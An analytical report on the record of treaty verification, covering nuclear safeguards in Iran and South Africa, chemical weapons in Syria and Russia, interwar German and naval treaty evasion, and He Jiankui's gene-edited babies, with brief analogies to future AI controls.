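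Iran's complaint illustrates the transparency–security trade-off, even though Iran also has an obvious interest in hiding what remains. Inspectors' reports describe the facilities an attacker would want to destroy, and both rounds of strikes followed findings by the agency. Iran accuses its enemies of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover. The State Department has since offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, and Iran says this could tempt inspectors to spy.

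Grossi said in November 2025 that the American and Israeli strikes, which destroyed equipment inspectors could see, had "considerably" delayed Iran's ability to make nuclear weapons. But the strikes also ended inspections that had taken place almost daily, and the world lost track of uranium that inspectors had measured. Whether the strikes made an Iranian bomb less likely depends mostly on whether Iran can recover that uranium and whether it has secret centrifuges, and the agency can't determine either.

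### South Africa opens its books

South Africa built six nuclear bombs in secret during the 1970s and 1980s. It had not joined the NPT, so the bombs did not violate the treaty. President F. W. de Klerk ended the programme soon after taking office in 1989. The Cold War was ending, Cuban troops were leaving Angola, and the government wanted to escape its isolation. It may also not have wanted to leave nuclear weapons to a future Black-majority government. South Africa dismantled the bombs, and it joined the treaty in July 1991.

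The South African government declared its highly enriched uranium to the agency but did not reveal that much of it had come from bombs. De Klerk told parliament about the bombs only in March 1993. By then officials had destroyed the weapon designs and many of the programme's papers, so inspectors used the enrichment plant's old operating records to estimate how much uranium it could have produced, and compared this with what the country still had. They also interviewed former staff, examined the bombs' remaining parts and watched workers fill in two test shafts in the Kalahari Desert.

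The agency concluded that the amounts were consistent with the declaration and found no sign that any bomb remained. It could not be certain, because a small percentage error in accounting for past production can amount to a lot of material, as it can in a large plant. If a plant has made a tonne of highly enriched uranium and the records are accurate to 3%, the uncertainty is 30 kg, more than a significant quantity. The conclusion is credible largely because South Africa let inspectors go wherever they asked and had nothing obvious to gain by keeping a bomb. North Korea had declared far less material, but its declaration was much harder to believe because it refused to show inspectors two waste sites.

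### How much of the restraint is due to safeguards

Nine states have nuclear weapons, and South Africa is the only other country to have built them. Maas counts 31 to 38 states that considered or began a weapons programme. By that count, 21 to 28 of them stopped before they had a bomb. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also gave up the Soviet weapons left on their territory. North Korea is the only country known to have built a bomb after joining the NPT as a non-nuclear state, and it left the treaty before testing one.

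This is a good record, but most parties never wanted a bomb, which is the selection problem Downs and colleagues describe. The few that did want one are a better test of inspections. In the mid-1970s South Korea was trying to buy a French plant to separate plutonium, and it gave up after the United States threatened their alliance. Taiwan stopped its weapons work in 1988 after Chang Hsien-yi, a senior nuclear scientist and CIA informant, fled to the United States. Washington then made Taiwan close the reactor it could have used to produce plutonium. Both countries were under safeguards, but American pressure ended the work. Iraq and North Korea were also under safeguards, but the United States had no alliance with either that it could threaten to end.

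Supplier controls have also slowed programmes. Since the 1970s, exporting countries have kept lists of nuclear goods that they sell only if the buyer accepts safeguards on them. After Iraq's purchases came to light, they added a list of dual-use items such as precision machine tools. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan got around these controls by selling centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea through a network of private companies. Libya gave up its programme in December 2003, two months after American and British officials had intercepted a shipload of centrifuge parts. Earlier safeguards inspections in Libya had not uncovered the programme.

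No one can say precisely how much each method contributed, because each depends on the others. A supplier that sells a reactor needs inspectors to check that the buyer uses it peacefully, and an ally can't apply pressure until it learns what the country is doing. Safeguards seem to have contributed mostly by making declared plants a poor source of bomb material. Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria all built or bought secret equipment instead, and Israel bombed Syria's undeclared reactor in 2007. The main exception is Iraq's crash programme, which turned to inspected fuel only when Iraq expected a war. A separate secret programme costs more and takes years longer than diverting material from an existing plant. It also requires more people and more foreign parts, so a defector or customs officer is more likely to expose it.

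## Destroyed stockpiles and hidden remainders: chemical weapons

Like nuclear safeguards, the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has worked much better for declared material than for undeclared sites, although its text gives inspectors wider powers than those safeguards do. Inspectors confirmed the destruction of every chemical weapon that any party had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes in all. But Syria kept undeclared weapons, and Russia very probably kept a small programme for assassinations.

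### Destroying what governments declared

The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids parties to make, keep or use chemical weapons and requires them to destroy any they own. It took effect in 1997 and now has 193 parties. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are not parties. The convention's inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague.

A party first declares its weapons and the plants that made them. Inspectors check this inventory against what is in the bunkers, then stay at the destruction plant while it runs to count shells and take samples. The United States destroyed the last declared munition in Kentucky on 7 July 2023 (OPCW, 2023). The OPCW puts the total destroyed since 1997 at 72,304 tonnes. Russia had declared roughly 40,000 tonnes and the United States nearly 30,000, about 97% of the total between them, according to the Arms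 Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*. Both countries finished years after the final deadline of 2012, but neither hid the delay.

This is a remarkable amount of disarmament, but the owners had limited use for most of what they destroyed. Both had nuclear weapons, and many of the shells were old and some leaked. In 1985, eight years before the treaty, Congress had already ordered the US Army to destroy most of its stock. The selection problem that Downs and colleagues describe therefore applies here too.

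### How chemical companies came to accept inspectors

A factory that makes pesticides or plastics may also be able to make ingredients for nerve gas, so the convention had to cover civilian industry. It lists chemicals in three schedules, which determine what companies must report and which plants inspectors visit. Schedule 1 contains poisons with almost no peaceful use, such as sarin. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, which is used to make both ink and mustard gas. Schedule 3 includes phosgene, a weapon in the First World War that plastics makers now use in huge quantities. The ban itself covers any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon, including chemicals on none of the lists, such as chlorine.

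Drug companies helped defeat the biological weapons protocol in 2001, whereas chemical companies had been helping to write their own inspection rules since the 1980s. They had a reputation to repair, especially after a German firm helped Libya build a poison gas plant at Rabta. Governments also ran trial inspections in working factories, which let companies see what inspectors would learn. Companies in countries that stayed out of the convention would have lost sales, because it restricts trade in listed chemicals with non-parties. The American chemical industry association estimated that its members could lose about $600 million a year in sales if the United States did not join.

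The rules protect trade secrets through "managed access". A company may cover equipment, switch off computer screens and keep inspectors out of certain rooms, but it must then find another way to answer their questions. When inspectors analyse a sample, they can set their instrument to search only for chemicals relevant to the convention and hide everything else. For a single sample, this comes close to Coe and Vaynman's ideal of an inspection that reveals cheating and nothing more.

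Routine inspection is weak because it is rare. Before the covid pandemic, inspectors made about 240 industrial visits a year and had roughly 5,000 plants to cover, an average of one visit per plant every 20 years. They visit riskier plants more often, but most plants get five days' notice. A company that made a forbidden ingredient for a month would probably have time to clean up. Routine visits still make it risky to build a large weapons programme inside a declared factory, much as nuclear safeguards make declared reactors a poor source of bomb material.

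### What Syria left out

In August 2013, rockets filled with sarin killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, outside Damascus. The United States threatened air strikes, and Syria joined the convention within weeks. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals (Arab News, *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*) and 41 facilities at 23 sites (Al-Bab, 2025). Ships took the chemicals abroad for destruction in 2014. Inspectors later verified that Syria had destroyed all 27 of its declared production facilities.

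Inspectors never accepted Syria's declaration as complete. Some samples contained traces of agents that Syria had not declared, and its explanations kept changing. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that inspectors had raised 26 issues since 2014. Only seven had been resolved by May 2026, and the other 19 involved potentially large quantities of agents and munitions.

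Meanwhile the attacks continued. International investigators have blamed Syrian government forces for these, among others:

| Attack | Poison | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Kafr Zita, October 2016 | Chlorine | OPCW, 2026 |
| Ltamenah, 24, 25 and 30 March 2017 | Sarin twice, chlorine once | OPCW, 2020 |
| Khan Shaykhun, April 2017 | Sarin | OPCW and UN jointly, 2017 |
| Douma, April 2018 | Chlorine | OPCW, 2023 |

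The chlorine attacks are weak evidence of hidden stocks, because any country may keep chlorine to purify water. Sarin has no such use, so Syria must have kept some of its ingredients or made more. Inspectors had sampled Syria's declared stock before it was destroyed. Chemists later found that impurities in the Khan Shaykhun sarin matched an ingredient from that stock, so samples taken during disarmament became evidence against the Syrian government.

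Naming a culprit was politically harder. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed an extension of the joint investigation in November 2017. In June 2018 the convention's parties voted to let the OPCW identify attackers itself. Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* describes the first such report, which found "reasonable grounds to believe" that Syrian forces were responsible for the Ltamenah attacks. In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare what it still had. Syria did nothing, and in April 2021 the parties suspended its voting rights, a trivial penalty for a government fighting for survival.

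### The search after Assad

Rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, and the new government invited inspectors to look wherever they wanted. Besides the 26 locations Syria had declared, the OPCW had information about more than 100 others that might have been involved in the chemical weapons program. By May 2026 its teams had visited more than 20 locations and concluded that at least four might belong in the declaration. Barrels buried at one site contained two chemical warfare agents.

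That month, inspectors found dozens of undeclared munitions in central Syria and near the northern coast. Syria's envoy counted more than 70 rockets and bombs, along with raw ingredients for sarin and equipment for mixing it (The National, *Syria finds remnants of Assad's chemical weapons*, 2026). *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta.

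The discovery shows that Assad's declaration was false. A British diplomat told the UN Security Council that it disproved his claim to have had no active programme after 2014, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Analyzing 34 Sealed Boxes of Documents Handed Over from Syria*. But the bombs and rockets that Syria began destroying in August could have been left over from before 2014. They were empty, according to the American statement in *The situation in the Middle East* (2026), an automatic transcript from the United Nations. The sarin attacks of 2017 are better evidence that the programme was still active.

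Syria amended its declaration in June 2026 to add a production facility, an ingredient for nerve agents and empty munitions. It regained its voting rights in July, and in August inspectors watched it destroy 42 bombs. The National's *Syria begins destroying chemical weapon materials in break with Assad era* (2026) reports that Russia's ambassador still had "reasonable doubts" about the OPCW's findings. The new government has a motive to discredit Assad, but inspectors saw and sampled the material themselves.

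The full extent of the programme may never be known, because Assad's officials hid or destroyed records and Israel bombed suspected chemical weapons sites after his fall. Syrian officials also reported 75 old cylinders at an abandoned military site, and somebody removed them and broke them up for scrap, according to The Syrian Observer's *Syria Advances in Eradicating the Chemical Weapons Legacy and Deepening International Cooperation*. Syria's envoy to the OPCW told Flatoff's magazine that he did not expect a completely accurate declaration. In November 2026 the OPCW's head reported more equipment that was probably for making or using chemical weapons, according to Syria's state news agency, SANA.

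The detection lag depends on what counts as detection. Inspectors doubted the declaration within a year, but they could not get physical access to the hidden munitions for more than 12 years, until after a revolution.

### Novichok

Russia destroyed the last of its declared stock in September 2017. Less than six months later, Sergei Skripal, a former Russian officer who had spied for Britain, collapsed with his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. British scientists identified the poison as a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed in secret. Laboratories working for the OPCW confirmed the identification and found the sample very pure. The Skripals survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died that summer after her partner found a discarded perfume bottle containing the poison.

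In August 2020 the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight from Siberia. German, French and Swedish laboratories found a Novichok nerve agent in his samples, and the OPCW's tests confirmed it.

Russia denies both poisonings. It also says it never had a Novichok programme, and it has never declared any Novichoks. The denial of the programme is hard to believe. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who worked on it, described it in a Moscow newspaper in 1992, and the authorities prosecuted him for revealing state secrets, which would make little sense if he had invented it. They later dropped the case. Despite his disclosure, the convention's parties did not add Novichoks to its schedules until 2019, after the Salisbury poisoning.

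The laboratory results identify the poison but not who used it. Chemists in other countries have made small amounts of Novichoks for research, so the case against Russia also needs other evidence. In Salisbury, British police traced the movements of Russian military intelligence officers. A British public inquiry concluded in December 2025 that President Putin must have authorised the attack.

Supervised destruction could not have prevented either poisoning. If inspectors had measured Russia's 40,000 tonnes to within 0.1%, the error would still have been 40 tonnes, far more than the few grams a perfume bottle holds. If the Novichok was never part of the declared stock, measuring that stock more accurately would not have helped.

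In 2026, European governments newly accused Russia of using the frog toxin epibatidine to poison Navalny in prison, where he died in 2024. The claim rests on tests by their laboratories. The Government of Sweden's *Joint statement by The UK, Sweden, France, Germany, and The Netherlands* (2026) calls poisoning highly likely. The version from Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office adds the ministers' concern that Russia "did not destroy all of its chemical weapons".

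According to the Russian outlet The Insider (2026), Russia rejected the charge and argued that toxins fall under the biological convention and outside the OPCW's remit. The legal argument is weak, since Schedule 1 lists two toxins, ricin and saxitoxin. The Insider also reports that a Russian state institute linked to Novichok published a method for making epibatidine in 2013. The publication shows that Russia could make the poison, but chemists elsewhere had long studied it as a possible painkiller. Russia's control of the prison is stronger evidence of its responsibility. In July Britain sanctioned two Russian researchers over the toxin, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UK sanctions Russians involved with chemical weapons that killed Navalny*.

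Britain's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, from November 2026, also accuses Russian troops of using riot control agents in Ukraine. The convention lets police use such agents, including tear gas, but forbids them as a method of warfare. The statement relies on a Ukrainian investigation and says the OPCW's staff had endorsed its methods. Russia called the campaign against it "groundless and unsubstantiated" and accused Ukraine of using toxic chemicals, according to TASS's *Russia says OPCW smear campaign against it has no basis*. Interfax-Ukraine reports that at the same meeting Russia failed for the fourth time in a row to win a seat on the Executive Council, with 46 votes to Poland's 117 and Estonia's 111.

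### Why nobody has demanded a challenge inspection

Any party to the convention can respond to suspicions like these by demanding a challenge inspection anywhere on another party's territory, and the host has no right to refuse. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members (31 of 41) vote against it within 12 hours. No party has ever demanded a challenge inspection.

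Countries have political reasons not to request an inspection. The treaty text published by the Federation of American Scientists requires the accuser to specify the site and the suspected breach, which may reveal a spy or a satellite's abilities. The accused can retaliate by demanding to see the accuser's own military laboratories. *Article IX* of the convention also urges parties to try consultation first. In 2021, 45 countries formally questioned Russia about Navalny, and Russia sent back questions. The United States accused Iran of violations for years without asking for an inspection, and Cuba did the same to the United States over the American base at Guantánamo Bay.

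The host has time to remove evidence before inspectors enter the site. It gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team lands and can then keep the team outside for up to 108 hours, or five days in all. Inspectors may check lorries that leave in the meantime, but not people or their private cars, so it would be hard to remove a factory, but someone could carry out a bottle of chemical agent.

Suppose a government is 90% sure that a rival has a secret chemical weapons laboratory, which could be in any of ten buildings. Inspectors choose one building, and there is a 50% chance that the rival clears it out before they enter. If the laboratory exists, they have a 5% chance of finding it. If they find nothing, the government should still be almost 90% sure, but the rival can present the result as proof of innocence.

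Some lawyers think governments have been too timid about requesting challenge inspections. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States should have requested one in April 2018, after the Douma attack, instead of bombing three Syrian sites. An inspection would have been a useful test of the American claims, because OPCW inspectors had visited one of the targets, a research centre at Barzah, in 2017 and found no forbidden activity. But a special decision of 2013 already gave inspectors the right to visit any site that another party to the convention linked to Syria's programme. Despite this right, the team sent to Douma, which reached Damascus within days of the attack, waited a week to enter the town.

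Supporters of challenge inspection can argue that the possibility of an inspection deters cheating, though other analysts warned early on that a right nobody used would lose its force. Both views are hard to test. Some proposals for AI suggest inspections that start automatically, which would spare governments from having to accuse each other, but inspectors would still need to know which building to search.

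## Breaches moved abroad or tolerated: Germany and Japan between the wars

The peace treaty after the First World War let inspectors go anywhere in Germany without a challenge procedure, so the German army moved some of its most incriminating work abroad. Inspectors discovered many of the violations inside Germany, but the Allied governments could not agree on what to do about them.

### What the Treaty of Versailles banned

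The Treaty of Versailles, which took effect in January 1920, limited the German army to 100,000 men and the navy to 15,000. It also banned conscription, the General Staff, tanks, poison gas, submarines and any air force, and it kept German troops out of the Rhineland, next to France. The victors had imposed these terms, and Germany still wanted most of what it had given up, so the selection problem that Downs and colleagues describe hardly arises.

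Three Allied commissions, for the army, navy and air force, checked that Germany carried out the terms. Article 205 of the treaty, reprinted with notes in the U.S. State Department's *Section IV.—Inter-Allied Commissions of Control (Art. 203 to 210)*, let them visit "any point whatever in German territory" as often as they wished. Germany had to hand over any documents they needed and pay their costs, which came to about 29 million gold marks. *Disarmament in Perspective* (Burns and Urquidi, 1968), a study for the US arms control agency, puts the army commission's staff at 337 officers and about 700 other soldiers. A British general who served on the commission thought this was far too few.

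The commissions started late. In the seven months between the treaty's signing and its entry into force, hundreds of thousands of weapons passed into private hands. Many civilian goods also had military uses. The same British general asked whether a field kitchen was war material. A colleague ruled on the difference between sporting and military rifles but admitted that practically the same machines made both. German liaison officers sometimes failed to appear for an inspection, which gave the officer in charge of the site an excuse to refuse entry. According to German History in Documents and Images' *The Versailles Treaty* (1919), the German army hid weapons from the outset and armed and trained an illegal reserve, the "black Reichswehr".

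The inspectors still achieved a lot. By August 1921, the Allies' military committee, chaired by Marshal Foch of France, accepted that Germany had cut its army to 100,000 men and destroyed the weapons it had to give up. The remaining disputes were about armed police, private militias, factories that could return to making arms, and missing records.

### Submarines in The Hague and pilots in Russia

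The inspectors' rights ended at the German border. At the peace conference, a speaker had warned that civil aviation could disguise an air force and that German aircraft makers already had a footing in neutral markets (*Paris Peace Conf. 180.03501/52*, minutes published by the US government). The French prime minister promised that his General Staff would look into it.

In 1922 German shipbuilders set up a submarine design office in The Hague, the Ingenieurskantoor voor Scheepsbouw, with money from the German navy. It designed boats for foreign customers, including Turkey, Spain and Finland, which kept German engineers in practice. Allied naval inspectors had seen a hint of such work in 1920, when they found a German firm making submarine conning towers, supposedly for a Dutch company. The Germans refused to show them the drawings. The treaty forbade Germany to build or acquire submarines,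 but it did not clearly forbid a Dutch company to design them for Finland. Burns and Urquidi think that private production abroad may have been a legal way around the treaty, even with a navy subsidy.

The army found a partner in the Soviet Union, which was also an outcast and wanted German technology. In March 1922 the army signed a preliminary contract with the aircraft maker Junkers to build planes there. General Hans von Seeckt, the head of the army, wrote that September that even the German government's official knowledge of the negotiations "must be entirely excluded". But leading members of every cabinet in the 1920s knew roughly what the army was doing, and some supported it.

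From 1925 the German army ran a flying school at Lipetsk, about 400 kilometres south-east of Moscow. The U.S. State Department's *Section III.—Air clauses (Art. 198 to 202)* summarises a 1926 agreement with the Allies that let at most 36 members of the German armed forces hold pilot's licences. By the time Lipetsk closed in 1933, it had trained about 120 fighter pilots and 100 observers. Officers formally left the army before they travelled and rejoined it when they came home. A tank school called Kama, near Kazan on the Volga, took its first students in 1929 and trained only about 30 German officers. German companies sent it prototype tanks that they called "tractors".

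The schools are harder to excuse legally than the design office, because the army ran them itself and the treaty forbade Germany to send military missions abroad. Moving the work abroad also had disadvantages. Everything had to travel to Russia in secret, the schools stayed small, and the Soviet government could have exposed them at any time. But Allied inspectors could not ask to see them. A ban on AI training would have the same gap if companies could move the work to a country not covered by the ban.

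### An exposure that changed little

The *Manchester Guardian* revealed the Soviet connection on 3 December 1926, about five years after it began. The newspaper described the Junkers factory in Russia and shipments of Soviet-made shells to Germany. Some of the information came from Junkers, which was quarrelling with the German army over the company's losses. On 16 December the Social Democrat Philipp Scheidemann repeated the charges in parliament, and the government fell the next day.

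The Allies still withdrew their inspectors. On 11 December, eight days after the article appeared, they announced that the last ones would leave at the end of January 1927, and they kept to that date. The flying school operated for almost seven more years, and the tank school had not yet opened.

Germans who wrote about secret rearmament ran a much greater risk than foreign journalists did. In March 1929 Carl von Ossietzky, the editor of the Berlin weekly *Die Weltbühne*, published an article by the aviation writer Walter Kreiser that described a secret military section at an airfield near Berlin and hinted that some of its aircraft were abroad. In November 1931, after a closed trial, Germany's highest court convicted both men of betraying military secrets and sentenced each to 18 months in prison. German courts held that a citizen owed loyalty to his own state even when it was breaking the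 law. As in Mirzayanov's case, the prosecution in effect confirmed the story.

Kreiser fled to France. Ossietzky went to prison. In February 1933, two months after his release, the Nazis arrested him and sent him to a concentration camp. He received the Nobel Peace Prize for 1935 and died in 1938, still under guard. Anyone in Germany who knew about Lipetsk could see the danger of talking about it. Grimes's model assumes a constant rate of leaks, but a government can lower that rate by punishing the first people who talk.

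### Limits on warships

Battleships are much harder to hide or move abroad than rifles. The Washington treaty of 1922 fixed the total tonnage of American, British, Japanese, French and Italian battleships and aircraft carriers in the ratio 5:5:3:1.75:1.75. It also limited each new battleship to 35,000 tons and each cruiser to 10,000. In 1930 the London treaty added limits on the total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but France and Italy did not join it. According to the U.S. State Department's *Section II.—Naval clauses (Art. 181 to 197)*, the two treaties governed the balance between about nine-tenths of the world's naval forces.

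Governments declared each ship's "standard displacement", its weight when ready for sea but without fuel or reserve water for the boilers. No inspectors checked the figure. A ship pushes aside its own weight in water, so observers who knew the shape of the hull could calculate its total weight from how deep it sat, but to find the standard displacement they also had to know how much fuel and water was on board. An extra 1,700 tons of steel would make a ship the size of the Italian cruiser *Gorizia*, about 183 metres long and 21 metres wide, sit roughly 60 centimetres deeper. A full load of oil weighed more than 2,000 tons, so an observer on the quayside could not easily tell an overweight cruiser with half-empty tanks from a legal one with full tanks.

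Three ships show how far declared weights could be from the truth. The actual weights are approximate because published figures differ by several hundred tons.

| Ship | Limit for one ship (tons) | Declared | Actual | Excess over declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mogami*, Japan, completed 1935 | 10,000 | 8,500 | 11,000 | 29% |
| *Gorizia*, Italy, completed 1931 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 11,700 | 17% |
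| *Bismarck*, Germany, completed 1940 | 35,000, then 45,000 from June 1938 | 35,000 | 41,000 | 17% |

Some excess weight is normal, since designers have to estimate the weight of thousands of parts before anyone builds them. Britain's *Nelson* came out more than 1,000 tons under the 35,000-ton limit, and its later *King George V*, also designed for 35,000 tons, came out about 1,700 tons over. An honest navy could therefore miss by about 5% in either direction, but an error of 17% is too large to explain this way.

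The Italian navy knew it could not fit the armour and speed it wanted within the 10,000-ton limit, and built a heavier ship anyway. In 1936 *Gorizia* went into dock at Gibraltar after a petrol explosion, and British dockyard staff could calculate that it was well over the limit, but Britain made no public protest.

The Japanese cruiser *Mogami* was heavier than declared, partly through deceit and partly through bad design. Japan had to keep the total weight of its light cruisers within a quota of about 100,000 tons, so understating each ship's weight left room for more of them. It declared *Mogami* at 8,500 tons, although the design was about 9,500. The designers had also tried to fit too many guns on a light, welded hull, which was damaged during trials, and repairs and strengthening added more weight. If its three sister ships were equally heavy, Japan concealed about 10,000 tons across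 the four, or a tenth of the quota. After Japan left the treaties at the end of 1936, it replaced the ships' guns with larger ones, and they became heavier still. This increase broke no rule, although the navy had planned for the larger guns from the start.

Germany also deliberately understated the weight of *Bismarck*. In an agreement with Britain that took effect in November 1937, Germany accepted the 35,000-ton limit for battleships. In June 1938, while *Bismarck* was still on the slipway, the two countries raised the limit to 45,000 tons because Japan seemed to be building larger ships. *Bismarck* would now have been legal at its true weight, but Germany kept declaring 35,000 tons, which broke its promise to exchange information about its ships.

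The limits still restrained all the navies they covered. The United States and Japan laid down no battleships between the signing of the Washington treaty and late 1937, when Japan was no longer bound by it. A navy that cheated had to build ships that could pass as legal, so they exceeded the limit by a fifth or a third rather than doubling it. Once free of the limits, Japan built the battleship *Yamato*, of about 64,000 tons. Japan had left the treaties openly, giving the required two years' notice in December 1934. This gave the other powers time to react, although they badly underestimated *Yamato* when they chose 45,000 tons as the new limit.

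### Iklé's question

In January 1961 the American strategist Fred Iklé published an article called "After Detection—What?" He thought that the debate on arms control paid too much attention to finding violations and too little to what happens next. A government that expects to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction" will cheat even if it is sure to be caught, as he wrote in a passage that Roberts (2001) quotes in *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*

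Detection deters only if the injured country can prove the violation, persuade its public and allies to accept the proof, and then punish the cheat. Suppose that each violation has a 90% chance of being proved, that the public accepts 80% of the proven cases, and that governments punish 70% of those. The chance of punishment is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%. With the prize of 100 and penalty of 50 used earlier, a cheat who keeps the prize only if he goes unpunished can expect to gain about 25. Deterrence would require a 67% chance of punishment, but even if every violation were proved, the chance would be only 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%.

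The size of the response matters too. *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé 1960), an earlier study for the research institute RAND, distinguished military measures that restore the situation that would have existed without a treaty from those that go further. If the only response to secret rearmament is to rearm as well, the cheat ends up no worse off than if there had never been a treaty, and gains if nobody notices. Iklé summed up the cheat's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". He wanted violators to expect a response that left them worse off, but recognised that this would mean higher military spending and a greater risk of an arms race for the countries that had kept the treaty. He also doubted that world opinion would harm a violator much, because people soon forget.

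### How the Allies responded to Germany

The Allies had trouble with each step. In 1920 they agreed that Germany was behind schedule but not on why. The British prime minister, David Lloyd George, thought the German government was too weak to do better, while the French premier, Alexandre Millerand, thought it was acting in bad faith. The inspectors also disagreed. The British general in charge of armaments could not name any definite violation except some guns made at Essen, but the report on fortifications described "passive obstruction".

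Public opinion, especially in Britain, was also turning against the treaty. The Allies had said German disarmament would make general disarmament possible, but then disarmed far less themselves. Many people came to think the terms were unjust, so proof that Germany had broken them caused little anger.

Threats could still work. In May 1921 the Allies threatened to occupy the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, unless Germany met its obligations, and most of the remaining disarmament followed within months. But when France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr in January 1923 over unpaid reparations, Germany refused to cooperate with their inspectors. Britain would not inspect without its allies, so the attempt to enforce reparations stopped disarmament inspections for most of the next two years.

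When inspections resumed in September 1924, teams made almost 800 visits in six weeks. They found that Germany had re-created the General Staff under another name and was giving short-term recruits illegal training. The Allies kept their troops in the northern Rhineland for about a year beyond the planned withdrawal date of January 1925. In June 1925 they sent Germany a list of 13 kinds of violation. Later that year, Germany accepted its western borders in the Locarno treaties. The Allies then withdrew the troops, and a year later the inspectors, before Germany had met all their demands. Locarno is a good example of Iklé's later warning that the injured country may not want to endanger policies that seem more important than punishing a violation.

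Responsibility then passed to the League of Nations, which had the right to inspect Germany but never used it. Foch's committee kept looking for violations in newspapers and trade catalogues. In one catalogue it found a German firm advertising military aircraft to be built by a branch in Copenhagen. British diplomats repeatedly refused to sign protests, arguing that enforcement was now the League's job.

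Britain had ample information about Germany's violations. In January 1930 the head of its army, General George Milne, listed eight kinds. His staff had noticed that the German defence ministry's telephone directory contained a section called "Generalstab" (general staff). The British attaché in Berlin estimated that about 7,000 men had received illegal training in 1929. A later report, covering 1931, described anti-tank guns that Germany passed off as dummies, with wooden barrels but real steel carriages and sights. Milne nevertheless concluded that the German army was not a threat to peace.

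Burns and Urquidi tentatively conclude from this record that ordinary intelligence was about as reliable as the inspectors, and that the violations before 1933 did not greatly strengthen Germany. They also claim that no important violation escaped notice, which fits poorly with their own evidence that the Allies did not know about the first Soviet deals. They point out that people who break treaties may avoid leaving documents for historians to find.

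Their judgement about military strength may be right for 1930, but it doesn't cover later years. Milne thought the German army was mainly preparing for a large expansion later. A hundred trained pilots were too few to win a war but could teach others, and a tested tank design could save years of work. The secret programmes shortened Germany's breakout time, even if they added little to the army the attachés could see.

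### The naval agreement of 1935

In March 1935 Adolf Hitler announced that Germany had an air force and would bring back conscription, so the violation was no longer secret. Britain, France and Italy condemned it. On 18 June, Britain signed an agreement that let Germany build a fleet up to 35% of the total tonnage of the British Commonwealth's navies, and up to 45% in submarines. The agreement replaced the naval clauses of Versailles between the two countries.

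Germany launched its first new submarine, *U-1*, three days before the agreement made it legal, and the navy put it into service 11 days after the agreement. Its design was closely related to that of a boat the office in The Hague had developed for Finland. The years of work abroad let Germany start building submarines almost as soon as it decided to.

Historians generally see the British decision as a policy choice, not an intelligence failure. British officials knew Germany was building a navy, but they also had to plan for a possible war with Japan and doubted anyone would use force to uphold Versailles. A German fleet limited to 35% of the size of Britain's, in categories the Admiralty could predict, seemed better than a fleet with no limit. Germany stayed well below that limit until it renounced the agreement in April 1939, though mostly because its shipyards could not build any faster.

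The agreement was a reasonable bargain for Britain if judged only by the size of the German navy. But Britain signed it without the consent of France and Italy, which had just joined it in condemning Germany. The agreement also rewarded Germany for its violation and showed it that a breach could lead to a better deal. Syria, by contrast, at least lost its voting rights in 2021.

British tolerance can't explain everything, because intelligence also failed on at least one important point. The Admiralty accepted Germany's figure of 35,000 tons for *Bismarck*. The declared draught (the depth of the hull below the water) was suspiciously shallow for such a wide and heavily armed ship, but British experts assumed Germany had designed it for the shallow Baltic.

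## Bans in medicine: gene-edited babies, cloning and prenatal sex tests

No foreign inspectors visit fertility clinics the way Allied officers could visit German factories. Countries that ban gene-edited babies, human cloning or prenatal sex tests rely on their own doctors, ethics committees, police and courts. Nobody has confirmed the birth of a cloned baby, and only one scientist is known to have produced gene-edited ones. But in India, hundreds of thousands of girls are missing from the births of a single year, mostly because doctors illegally reveal the sex of the fetus.

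### He Jiankui's forged approval

The Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui edited human embryos with CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. He wanted to disable a gene that most strains of HIV need to infect a cell. One woman gave birth to twin girls from these embryos in autumn 2018, and another had a baby from an edited embryo the next year. The fathers had HIV, but clinics could already wash sperm to keep it from passing on the virus. The editing therefore offered the children little benefit, and it could have caused harmful mutations elsewhere in their DNA.

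Chinese health ministry rules from 2003 banned clinics from altering the genes of embryos meant for reproduction. These rules were not criminal law, and a clinic that broke the regulations on assisted reproduction risked a fine of at most 30,000 yuan, about $4,500. In practice the ban depended on hospital ethics committees. According to South China Morning Post's *China’s gene-editing ‘Frankenstein’ jailed for three years in modified baby case*, He Jiankui forged documents to get past the ethics review and gave doctors false information so that they unknowingly implanted edited embryos. China also barred HIV-positive patients from assisted reproduction, and KFF Health News' *Scientist Who Caused Global Upheaval Over Genetically Edited Babies Sentenced In China* reports that he forged blood tests to get around this.

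Several American scientists knew about the plan or the pregnancy. Michael Deem of Rice University, who had supervised He's doctorate, told the Associated Press that he was in China when some of the couples consented, though his lawyers later denied that he took part in research on humans. Stephen Quake of Stanford, another former supervisor, heard of the plan in 2016 and advised He to get ethical approval. Stanford later cleared him of wrongdoing. The Nobel laureate Craig Mello learned of the pregnancy in April 2018, objected by email, and remained an adviser to one of He's companies. None of them made the experiment public. They had no clear duty to report it and no obvious place to do so. In 2021 a World Health Organization committee recommended creating a way to report such work.

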